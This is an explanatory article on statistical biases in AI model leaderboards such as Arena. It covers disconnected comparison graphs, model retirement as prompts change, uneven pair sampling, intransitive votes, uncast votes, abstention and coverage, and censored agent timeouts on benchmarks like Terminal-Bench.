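| True rating | 1450 | 1390 | 1250 | 1200 | 1150 | 1101 | 1000 |

They ran 2,000 battles in two ways. When every model could meet every other, the ranking matched the true order: A, B, C, D, F, E, G. When they restricted which models could meet, A, B and C kept their places but D, E, F and G were misplaced.

They call the restricted graph both "sparse" and "disconnected", but these are different problems. Ratings from a sparse but connected graph are noisy, and more battles would improve them. If the graph is disconnected, the battles can't determine how models in separate groups compare, although the software may still print a single ranking. Many fitting programs start every model at the same strength and adjust the strengths step by step. If two groups never meet, nothing shifts the average of one group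 relative to the other, so the program in effect treats the groups as equally good on average.

Suppose that, among the seven rated models, A, B and C meet only one another, and so do D, E, F and G. However many battles there are, such a program would put D level with A at the top and G level with C at the bottom, although the true ratings in each pair differ by 250 points.

The simulation shows that a disconnected graph can produce a wrong ranking, but not that Arena's graph is disconnected. Singh and colleagues write only that it could "potentially become disconnected". They had collected nearly two million real battles, most of which included the names of both models and the winner. They could have used this data to check whether the graph was connected for much of Arena's history, but they report only the simulation.

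Arena's comparison graph seems unlikely to split. Arena explained in August 2025 that retired models' battles stay in the calculation even when the models are no longer listed, so retirement doesn't erase existing links. Even by the audit's count, 38 models were still active in the spring of 2025, and new models could be compared with them. The graph could split only if a whole generation of models were retired before the next one was added.

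### When the questions change

The other condition, that the contest stays the same, is harder to meet. Singh and colleagues found that the share of English prompts fell from over 80 percent in April 2023 to nearly 50 percent in January 2025. Elsewhere they report that the share of other languages rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent, which implies a smaller fall in English, from about 76 to 56 percent. Russian rose from 1 percent of prompts to 15.7 percent by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2 percent by January 2025.

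The public data the researchers used ends in August 2024, so the later figures seem to come only from battles involving Cohere's models. This probably makes little difference, because users write their first prompt before they know which models will answer.

The mix changed again in 2026. In March, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting the votes. Arena says these battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. It corrected the ratings for two biases in the new votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the one already in the chat. Neither correction adjusts for the change in prompts. Models that retired before March have no votes from these battles.

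Singh and colleagues used a second simulation to show what retirement can do when the questions change. Four models compete on two types of task. The first 1,000 battles are mostly on Task 1, and the next 1,000 shift towards Task 2. In one version all four models stay throughout. In the other, D retires after the first 1,000 battles. These are the win rates the researchers chose, with a tie counted as half a win:

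| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

D is the weakest model on Task 1 but beats both B and C easily on Task 2. Singh and colleagues report that retiring D pushed A and D down the ranking and moved B and C up. If all active pairs meet equally often, the win rates imply these orders:

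| Battles counted | Order, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| Task 1 only | B, C, A, D |
| Task 2 only | A, D, B, C |
| Both phases, nobody retires | A, B, D, C |
| Both phases, D retires halfway | B, A, C, D |

D falls to last place because it retires before the tasks that suit it arrive. A and B also change places, although neither of them retired. B's record against D comes almost entirely from Task 1, where B won nine times in ten. If D had stayed, B would have lost four in five of its Task 2 battles against D, and A would have won four in five. Without those results, B ranks above A.

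The swap between A and B depends on an unusual choice of win rates. On Task 2, A beats D 80 percent of the time and D beats B 80 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A would then beat B about 94 percent of the time, but the researchers set the figure at 60 percent, so one number per model does not describe the results even within a single task. If the results on each task did follow the formula and each model's overall win rate on that task stayed the same, D would still fall from third to last, but A would stay ahead of B.

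The swap is also hard to detect in one run. With no models retired, A's expected lead over B is only about nine points, with a standard error of about 14 after 2,000 battles, so B would come first by chance in roughly one run in four.

Singh and colleagues treat the order without retirement as the true one, which is reasonable if the ranking is meant to summarise the whole period. But someone choosing a model for Task 2 would want the order A, D, B, C, and keeping D active only moves it from fourth place to third. When the questions change, old votes can keep an active model's rank too low as well, but it can at least collect new votes to offset them.

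The November 2026 ranking may contain an example. IT之家 lists Claude Opus 4.6 (High) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) with the same score, 1503. Opus 4.6 has been on the site since February, and some of its 84,188 votes predate the May change. Fable 5.2 is new to the list, and its 5,216 votes are all recent. The two scores therefore summarise performance on somewhat different questions. New battles can correct any resulting error while both models remain active, but if Arena retired Opus 4.6, its mix of old and new questions would no longer change.

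Arena sometimes sets old votes aside. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. It can't do this for a model that has no recent votes.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many points Arena's real scores have gained or lost because prompts changed. Even a small effect could matter near the top, where two points separated seventh place from tenth in the November ranking.

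### The last reading of a departed patient

Clinical trials have a close parallel, called last observation carried forward. If a patient leaves a one-year trial after four months, the analyst uses the four-month reading as the one-year result. The method is simple and keeps every patient in the analysis, and analysts used it widely in drug trials for decades. Many people also thought it cautious, since it assumes that patients don't improve after they leave.

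Carrying each patient's last reading forward is not always cautious, because it can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose patients with a disease lose one point a month on a health scale, and a drug does nothing to slow the loss. Everyone on placebo stays for the full year and loses 12 points. Side effects drive half of the treated patients out after four months, when they have lost only four points. If the analyst carries those readings forward, the treated group's average loss is eight points, and the drug appears to have prevented a loss of four. This happens even if the patients who leave are no different from those who stay, so the method can be biased even when results are missing completely at random. For an illness that usually improves with time, the same early departures would make the drug look worse than it is.

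Carrying a reading forward also hides uncertainty, because the analysis treats a guess about month twelve as a measurement. In 2010 an expert panel of the US National Research Council advised against using the method as a trial's main analysis unless its assumptions were scientifically justified. Statisticians increasingly use models that estimate the later readings of a patient who dropped out from all the earlier readings and from similar patients who stayed.

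A retired model's score has the same basic weakness, because it presents an old result as a current one. But while patients change after they leave, a retired model usually stays the same, and the questions and opponents change around it. Its old score is still a fair record of how it did at the time, which may be all that a historian of AI needs. It misleads readers who take it as a forecast for today's questions.

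A retired model's rating can still rise or fall, because the Bradley-Terry calculation estimates all the strengths together and new votes change the ratings of its old opponents. If those opponents do well on the new questions, the retired model's rating rises with theirs, whether or not it would have done well itself. The retired model's old battles also affect the ratings of active models, whereas carrying one patient's reading forward in a trial does not alter anyone else's.

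A site can put a retired model back into battles as long as someone still runs it, whereas researchers usually can't recover the readings they miss after a patient leaves a study. Open models are the easiest to bring back because anyone with the hardware can run them, and they had the highest retirement rates in the audit.

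## Does it matter that some pairs are compared more often than others?

Retiring a model ends its comparisons. The site chooses which of the remaining models to compare, and it may favour new models, strong ones or close matches. If a single strength per model accurately describes how people vote, comparing some pairs more often than others makes some ratings less precise but doesn't bias any of them. If it doesn't, the ratings are a compromise between conflicting results, and the pairs compared most often influence them most.

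### When an uneven schedule is harmless

Suppose a site chooses each pair after looking at all the votes so far. The probability of the whole record is then a long product, with two factors for every battle:

P(the site picks this pair | earlier votes) × P(this model wins | this pair, the strengths)

Only the second factor contains the strengths. The first depends on votes already in the record and has the same value whatever the true strengths are, so it can't affect which strengths make the record most probable. An analyst can leave it out and get the same ratings. Statisticians call such missing data ignorable. The conditions, from Rubin's 1976 paper, are that the results are missing at random and that the rule that decides what to observe shares no unknown quantities with what the analyst wants to estimate.

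If a site gives a model more battles because it has been winning, the extra battles don't distort its rating much, since the model still wins or loses them at its usual rate. The rating can be off in very small samples. Suppose a model that wins half its battles gets a second battle only if it wins the first. It finishes with no wins from one battle half the time, one win from two a quarter of the time, and two wins from two a quarter of the time, so its win rate averages 37.5 percent instead of 50. This error shrinks as votes accumulate, and it is negligible for a model with thousands of them.

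An uneven schedule does change the precision of the estimated rating gaps. Suppose three equally strong models, A, B and C, have 12,000 battles in total. With 4,000 battles per pair, the standard error of every rating gap is about 4.5 points. If A and B are compared ten times as often as either is compared with C, the standard error falls to 3.4 points for the gap between A and B but rises to 8 for the gap between A and C.

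Some uneven schedules are better than an even one. A vote between two equal models carries about 2.4 times as much information as a vote in a match that the favourite wins 88 percent of the time. In a 2024 paper on the site's methods, LMSYS reported that it was already concentrating votes on closely matched pairs, and proposed a more systematic rule. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about it:

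√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

n is the number of votes the pair already has, and V measures how variable its results are. If two pairs have the same V, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up next as one with 1,000. The rule doesn't depend on who made the models and uses only recorded data, so the schedule it produces is ignorable.

A schedule stops being ignorable when the site chooses pairs using information that affects the vote and is missing from the analyst's data. Suppose model X beats Y in 70 percent of battles about coding and 40 percent of the rest, and half of all questions are about coding. Over all questions X wins 55 percent, a lead of 35 rating points. If the site pairs them on coding questions nine times in ten, X wins 67 percent and its lead grows to 123 points. An analyst can correct for this if the data include which battles were about coding, but not if they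 include only the models' names and the winners.

### When the schedule helps decide the order

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce these results, because A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. The software still returns three ratings. It picks strengths that make each model's predicted number of wins match its actual total across all its battles.

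Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, every model wins half its battles and all three have the same rating. If A and B instead meet 1,000 times, and each meets C 100 times, A wins 640 of its 1,100 battles (58 percent), C wins 100 of 200 (50 percent), and B wins 460 of 1,100 (42 percent). The ratings follow the same order, although the win rate within each pair has not changed.

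| Pair that meets ten times as often as the others | Order | First place's lead over last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All tied | 0 points |
| A and B | A, C, B | 60 points |
| B and C | B, A, C | 60 points |
| C and A | C, B, A | 60 points |

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows that the winner of the most common pairing ranks first in any cycle of this kind when the other two pairings are equally common. Even if A and B meet only twice as often as the other pairs, A leads B by 28 points.

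More votes only narrow the interval around a 60-point lead that the schedule created. The battles that didn't happen are still missing at random, but the formula now predicts their results badly. When A and B meet most often, it gives A a 54 percent chance of beating C, although the real chance is 40 percent.

Comparisons can cause trouble even without a cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, and two groups of users. Sixty percent of users rank the models from a down to f, and 40 percent rank them in reverse. Every model then beats every later one 60 percent of the time, so there is no cycle and model a is the natural leader. But the Bradley-Terry formula adds up the gaps between neighbours, so it predicts that a beats c 69 percent of the time.

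Because of this mismatch, a lopsided schedule can rank one model above another that beats it more often than not. Suppose a fights almost all its battles against f, b fights almost all its battles against e, and e and f meet often. Both a and e are rated about 70 points above f, and b is rated about 70 points above e, so b ranks first, about 70 points ahead of a. Yet a wins 60 percent of the rare battles between a and b.

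In its 2024 paper, LMSYS corrects for this by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would pick that pair. In the three-model cycle, this cuts the weight of each A–B vote to a tenth of the others and restores the three-way tie. Reweighting also makes the estimates less precise. With three equal models and the lopsided 12,000 battles from earlier, it raises the standard error for A against B from 3.4 to 5.7 points, because it discounts most of the votes between them. If one strength per model were correct, reweighting would reduce precision without any benefit.

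Reweighting makes the ratings independent of how often each pair met, but they still depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose the cycle contains three identical copies of B instead of one, and every pair meets equally often. A now rates about 28 points above the copies of B, and C about 28 points below them, because A has gained two opponents it usually beats and C has gained two it usually loses to. Arena's claim of unbiased scores therefore holds for one particular target, the score a model would get if it met every other model in the pool equally often. That target is sensible, but it can change when developers enter many similar models or the site retires others.

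### Does one strength per model describe Arena's votes?

People's choices can be circular for ordinary reasons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, explains that this can happen when objects have several qualities and different qualities decide different comparisons. A user might prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes a way to split a set of results into a part that fits a single ranking and a circular part. In the three-model example, the part that fits a ranking is zero. The practical question is how large the circular part is on a real leaderboard.

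The most detailed test on Arena looks for a different failure, involving closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old argument in the theory of choice that when two options are nearly the same, most of what people like or dislike about them cancels out. The choice then depends on a few small differences, and the better option wins by more than its general popularity would suggest. The classic example is two recordings of the same piece of music. If this is true of chatbots, votes between two versions of one model should be more one-sided than their ratings imply.

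The researchers used 1.8 million public votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from the same generation, two models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with one change:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs, and the data determine it for the other three kinds. If k is above 1, votes are more one-sided than the gap in strength implies. Leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 other votes, they found:

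| Kind of pair | Multiplier k | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other pairs from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent. In one example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which implies a gap of 105 points on Arena's scale. The two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of 60.3 percent, or a gap of 73 points. The published gap must fall between the two, and it gets closer to 105 the more often the site pairs the two Llamas, unless the site reweights the votes.

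Heavy sampling at launch doesn't seem to explain this result. Arena shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor. If related models met mostly in those weeks and faced other opponents later, a change in the users or their questions could make the votes between them look unusually one-sided. Bakshi and colleagues checked for this in four ways. When they gave each model a separate strength for every week, the multipliers stayed almost the same, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, the multiplier for versions rose to 1.64. For 387 unrelated pairs that had launched within two weeks of each other, the multiplier was 0.99. Finally, the share of a pair's votes that came at launch made no difference.

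The size of the effect is less certain. In a newer set of 135,634 votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differ clearly from 1, but with the same 50-vote minimum as in the main analysis, each one's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowered the multipliers in the larger data set to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Those are probably the better guide to the ratings Arena publishes.

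None of this changes the leaderboard's order much. About 89 percent of the votes compare unrelated models, and for those pairs, results against shared opponents predict the direct results well. Correcting for models being in the same family moved the average model by 2.2 points and the most affected one by eight, and no related pair changed places. In the 2025 data, however, a correction based on the similarity of models' answers moved some models by up to 21 points, which could matter for models with close scores.

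The researchers also fitted a more flexible formula that allows circular preferences, and it predicted new votes hardly any better than the ordinary one. So large cycles are probably uncommon on Arena, at least in the data up to mid-2025. Still, giving each model a single strength doesn't fit the votes exactly. In the 2024 data, the votes differed from the formula's predictions by more than chance would explain, with about 1.7 times the expected variance. A cycle among three or four models at the top, where a few points decide the order, could also go unnoticed in an average over thousands of pairs.

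A buyer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should look at battles between the two. The researchers estimate that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure the win rate to within three percentage points. An estimate based on the two versions' battles with other models stays about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes it uses.

### How uneven Arena's sampling has been

In early 2025, Singh and colleagues measured how often models appeared in the battles they had collected from the site. They defined a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles that included it. For each developer, they recorded the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day.

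| Developer | Highest daily sampling rate |
| --- | --- |
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

If the 38 or so public models then in service had been compared equally often, each would have appeared in about 5 percent of battles, and in fewer once the private models are included. Highest daily rates overstate the typical difference. The researchers collected only about 150 battles a day, so chance alone could move a rate by several points, and a developer with many models has more chances of an unusually high day. But chance can't explain a difference as large as 3 percent versus 34 percent. Arena had committed to a consistent sampling rate across models in December 2024, just before these measurements.

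In its reply, Arena did not dispute that some models appear more often. It said that it shows the best models more, "regardless of provider", because this makes the site better for users, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This policy is reasonable for a free chat service, and it is close to the harmless case above because a model's past votes decide how often it appears. It mainly affects the ratings' precision. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a standard error about three times as large.

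The two sides also disagreed about how much of the site's activity involved open models. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8 percent, and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. Most of this dispute is about definitions. In the published audit, fully open-source models received 8.9 percent of the data and open-weight models received 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure. The imbalance remains when both kinds count as open, because together they were 51 percent of the models in the audit (124 of 243). Per model, proprietary systems received about 1.4 times as much data as open-weight ones and 2.4 times as much as fully open-source ones. Some of that difference may come from how strong the models were and how long they stayed in service.

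Extra battles can also help a developer in a way unrelated to missing data. Each battle sends a real user's question to the developer's servers, and the developer can learn from it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The version with no Arena material beat a rival model 23.5 percent of the time, and the version with 70 percent Arena material beat it 49.9 percent of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

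Arena pointed out that this was a fixed test without human voters, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to its ratings. That objection is fair, though ArenaHard results follow Arena's rankings closely. Any gain of this kind would be real in the sense that Arena's users would like the answers better, so reweighting votes would not and should not remove it.

The researchers asked Arena to return to the rule its founders had proposed, which gives priority to uncertain pairs. Arena has instead kept a roughly even schedule. Its policy of April 30, 2026 described a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as more frequent sampling of new and leading models. The current policy omits that example and mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". It also requires at least one public model in every battle and two in at least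 20 percent of battles, so up to 80 percent of battles could involve an unreleased model.

Arena changed the calculation in July 2025, introducing what it called an improved scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. As expected, it reported wider intervals and more ties. LMArena's *arena rank*, which announced the public release of the ranking code, lists reweighting among the upgrades of the preceding months. The ratings that the audit examined in early 2025 may therefore have had no such correction, or a weaker one, even though the founders had published the formula a year earlier. Outsiders can now inspect the code, but without all the votes they can't recalculate the whole leaderboard with different weights.

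### Votes that nobody casts

Arena controls which models are compared, but users decide whether to vote. Undecided users can keep chatting until they see a difference, or press a button for a tie or for two bad answers, but many leave without voting.

It is hard to establish what share of conversations end in a vote. The investment-research firm Sacra counted 700 million conversations and 82 million votes on Arena by June 2026, but the first figure may include ordinary chats with a single model, where there is nothing to vote on. The French government runs a similar site and publishes more of its data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. These figures don't give a voting rate either, since one conversation can contain several prompts.

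Whether the silence matters depends on who stays silent. Suppose that, in battles between X and Y, a share v_X of the users who prefer X go on to vote, and a share v_Y of those who prefer Y. Then:

recorded odds for X = true odds × (v_X / v_Y)

If people who prefer model X are as likely to vote as people who prefer model Y, the missing votes make the scores less precise but don't bias them. This is true even if some pairs or topics get far fewer votes than others, as long as the two groups vote at the same rate within each pair and topic. But if 22 percent of the people who prefer X vote and only 20 percent of those who prefer Y do, X's score is inflated by about 17 points relative to Y's. That is more than the best of 27 identical versions would be expected to gain by luck if each were tested on 3,000 votes.

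This bias would be very hard to detect. If each model has its own voting share v_i, the recorded log-odds are (s_i + ln v_i) − (s_j + ln v_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a slightly different strength for each model. The formula therefore fits the recorded votes as well as it would have fitted the complete ones, and neither collecting more votes nor comparing every pair equally often would reveal the bias.

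The shares could plausibly differ for several reasons. A user who gets a complete answer may close the window without voting, so some wins could go unrecorded for a model that satisfies people quickly. A striking or funny answer might prompt votes from people who otherwise wouldn't vote. If one model is slow, users may leave before it finishes, and they may do this most often on the long, hard questions where it would have done best. These effects could bias scores in different directions, and nobody has measured their size on Arena.

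Users with no preference are another source of missing votes. Suppose that of 100 users, 40 prefer X, 30 prefer Y and 30 can't choose. If the last group press the tie button and ties count as half wins, X gets 55 percent, a lead of 35 rating points. If they leave without voting, X gets 57 percent and leads by 50. When this happens in every battle, the gaps between models widen but their order changes little. Arena's newer battles, which take place inside ordinary chats, leave out these users by design. According to its changelog, Arena discards the result when the user skips, so every vote it counts from these battles is for one model or the other.

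Arena also removes some votes after users cast them. A filter for repeated questions, strengthened in July 2025, removed around 10 percent of votes, and another for questions that try to expose a model's identity removed less than 4 percent. Both select votes by the question asked, so they change the mix of questions but don't directly favour either answer. A third filter, introduced in September 2025, removes the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. It is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily. If it also caught people with unusual but sincere tastes, it would remove votes because of the preferences they expressed.

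The French data could help settle whether users who do not vote prefer different models from those who do. Conversations, votes and reactions to single messages are in separate public data sets, and some people presumably react to a message without ever voting on the conversation. A researcher could check whether these people's reactions favour the same models as the votes. Termignon and colleagues do not make this comparison, though they use both reactions and votes in their ranking and warn that self-selection affects it. The comparison would still leave out users who neither vote nor react. To learn their preferences, a site would have to ask a random sample of them which answer they had preferred.

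## What happens to a score when a model skips or does not finish hard tasks?

A model's behaviour often determines which tasks it has results for. If the leaderboard counts only the questions a model answered, the model raises its average by declining hard ones, as Model B did on the 100-task benchmark. If the leaderboard instead counts every missing result as a failure, a server crash can lower a score as much as a wrong answer.

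### Why tasks end without a result

The five common causes differ in how closely they follow the difficulty of the task and the nature of the model.

| Cause | Link to difficulty | Link to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model declines to answer | Strong | Strong, since some models almost always guess |
| A safety filter refuses | Weak, since it depends mostly on the subject | Strong, since each developer sets its own filter |
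| The run hits a time or token limit | Strong | Strong, since slow or wordy models hit it more often |
| The service fails | Indirect, through the length of the run | Varies with the company that hosts the model |
| The grader cannot read the output | Usually weak | Strong, since it depends on how the model presents or ends its work |

Declining is the clearest case of results missing not at random, because a model usually declines when it is unsure, and it would probably have been wrong more often on those questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six models for Arabic and English, compares them with other models on *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of short factual questions. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three leading ones, guessed at almost every question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais 3 models mostly said that they did not know. The developers were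 testing their own models, but the difference is very large.

A safety filter may be as likely to block an easy question about viruses as a hard one. This blocking mainly affects benchmarks with many questions on sensitive subjects, where it can hide a model's ability to answer correctly.

Random service failures interrupt long runs more often than short ones. If a server has a 5 percent chance of failing in any hour, it will interrupt just under 1 percent of ten-minute runs and 26 percent of six-hour runs. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so random crashes remove more of them. An analyst who knows which task each lost run was on can allow for this. Knowing the task is not enough if the agent caused the crash, for instance by using up the machine's memory.

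### Coverage and accuracy on attempted tasks

Let N be the number of tasks, A the number a model attempts, and C the number it gets right. Then:

coverage = A / N

accuracy on attempted tasks = C / A

overall accuracy = C / N = coverage × accuracy on attempted tasks

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted tasks, also called selective accuracy, by skipping any task on which its chance of success is below its current average. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 40, a 50 percent chance on each of another 30, and a 10 percent chance on each of the last 30.

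| Questions the model answers | Coverage | Accuracy on attempted tasks | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| All but the 30 hardest | 70% | 73% | 51% |
| Only the 40 easiest | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Skipping raises its accuracy on the questions it answers only because it can identify which questions it is likely to miss. If it skipped questions at random, that accuracy would stay at about 54 percent. Identifying likely errors is useful in itself, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore reports coverage together with the error rate on answered questions, and does not treat low coverage alone as a failure.

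*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) publishes both figures for eight models. Its questions are multiple-choice, with four possible answers and the option to abstain. In half of them none of the four answers is right, so the model should abstain. These are the results for two of the models, with the second and fourth rows worked out from the other two:

| | ChatGPT Astra | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
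| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 68.6% | 1.1% |
| Coverage | 31.4% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 54.0% | 29.1% |
| Picked a right answer, out of all questions | 17% | 29% |

Astra has the highest accuracy on the questions it answers, but Sol picked the right answer to many more questions. Half the questions have no right answer to pick, so 50 percent would be a perfect result in the last row.

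Astra also abstained on 63 percent of the questions that did have a right answer. Based on the published figures, it must have gotten more than 90 percent of the ones it answered right, but it answered so few that its score across all of these questions was only about 34 percent, compared with about 58 percent for Sol. If Astra had guessed at random on the questions it declined, it would have scored about 50 percent. To match Sol, it would have needed to get 38 percent of the declined questions right, and we can't tell from the record whether it would have.

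How often a model abstains also depends on how the question is asked. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test in which groups of questions share a pool of answers, some of which the testers remove. Two Gemini models differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy but by 42 points in how often they answered questions whose correct answer had been removed. When the testers added a "none" option, all eleven models answered fewer of these questions, but ten of them also declined more questions that they could have answered. Coverage measured in one format may therefore be a poor guide to coverage in another.

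AA-Omniscience, a factual recall benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a different denominator for its hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting with the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and an overall index of 46. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to about 10 percent. It was right on roughly 76 percent of the questions it attempted, which sounds much better than its hallucination rate of nearly 70 percent, though both figures are correct.

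A weak model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. The company's main index weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10 percent and avoiding hallucination at 5 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index uses both as plain percentages, a model that declines every question earns five points, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

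### Timeouts and solving times

A timeout is a censored result. If T is the time the agent would have needed to solve the task and L is the time limit, a timeout shows only that T is greater than L. The pass rate under a fixed limit estimates the probability that T is at most L. This quantity is well defined, but it depends on the limit and rewards speed as well as ability.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the time limit matters on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed trials were timeouts. The share varied with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It was 68 percent under Claude Code and 18 percent under Gemini CLI, although different models ran under each.

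They then gave some agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2, and the longer limits closed most or all of this gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's lead therefore came from speed. At the longest limit, few agents other than the small Qwen 3.5 models still ran out of time, but some tasks remained unsolved.

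An agent can run out of time and still pass a task. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent leaves the computer in, and 11.8 percent of graded timeouts passed. In those trials the agent had done the work but had not yet stopped, perhaps because it was still checking. Giving every timeout a zero would have counted these passes as failures.

When runs end at different times, medical statisticians use a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of cases in which an event has not yet happened. For agents, the event is solving the task. At each moment when at least one run succeeds, let n be the number of runs still going just before it and d the number that succeed. Then:

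share still unsolved at time t = product of (1 − d/n) over all such moments up to t

A run that stops early counts toward n only until it stops, so the estimate includes the time it ran and requires no guess about its result.

Suppose an agent starts 100 runs and solves 20 in the first hour. The tester then has to stop 40 of the other 80 because another team needs the machines. Of the 40 that continue, ten succeed in the second hour. Calculated in one-hour steps, the share still unsolved after two hours is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 60 percent, so the curve shows 40 percent solved by then. Counting the stopped runs as failures would give 30 percent, and leaving them out would give 30 of 60, or 50 percent. If the tester chose the 40 runs at random, 40 percent is the best estimate, because the stopped runs would have produced about ten more successes.

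Now suppose instead that the agent gave up on those 40 runs because it was stuck, and that none of them would have succeeded. The true share is 30 percent, but the curve still gives 40 percent because the data are the same. A second agent with the same 30 successes that never gives up would get 30 percent, so the first would appear ten points better only because it quits. The same thing happens if a tester saves money by stopping runs that are going badly. In both cases the censoring is informative, and the curve can't correct for it.

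If an agent gives up on its own, the simplest correction is to count the run as unsolved and keep it in the denominator. If a tester ended the run, its outcome is unknown, and the only sure way to learn how such runs would end is to let some of them continue.

Even fixed time limits can distort a curve that combines several tasks. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own limit. If task authors gave harder tasks more time, the easier tasks would drop out of the combined curve first, and its later part would describe mainly hard tasks. Plotting a separate curve for each task avoids this.

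Some benchmarks choose tasks that fit each model's output limit, so different models may get different tasks. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate puzzles and leave out any whose shortest solution would exceed the model's limit. They also adjust the size of a puzzle to the model. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes 2^n − 1 moves with n disks. They test a model with a 32,000-token limit on up to eight disks (255 moves) and suggest that one with a 128,000-token limit could handle ten (1,023 moves). This is fair to the first model in that its answer can fit within the limit. But if the second model has a lower average because it also attempted the longer puzzles, the two averages don't show which model is better at the puzzles both could attempt.

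### Trials that testers filter out

To study how Terminal-Bench trials ended, Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, completed wrong answers, and agent timeouts. They excluded the roughly 27 percent of the original trials that were lost to infrastructure failures, such as provider interruptions, login errors, crashed test environments, and setup that took too long.

If 27 percent of trials are missing, an agent that passed half of the rest could have passed anywhere from 36.5 to 63.5 percent of the full set, depending on how it would have done on the missing ones. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but many leaderboard places are only a point or two apart, so the missing trials could still change an agent's rank.

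If the filtered trials were spread evenly across agents and tasks, removing them probably wouldn't change the ranking much. Buchanan and colleagues don't break them down by agent or task, so readers can't check. Some unevenness seems likely, because provider interruptions and login errors depend on which company serves the model, and the study used models from several companies. Crashes and slow setup depend on the task, since some tasks need more memory or software than others.

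Such errors can affect some models much more than others. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Runtime errors accounted for 9.8 percent of the selected trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.6 to 1.9 percent for four other models, and none for the other 13 combinations. With these errors counted as unsolved, Sonnet 4.6 solved 38.3 percent of its trials and ranked twelfth. Excluding them for every combination would raise its score to 42.5 percent and its rank to eighth.

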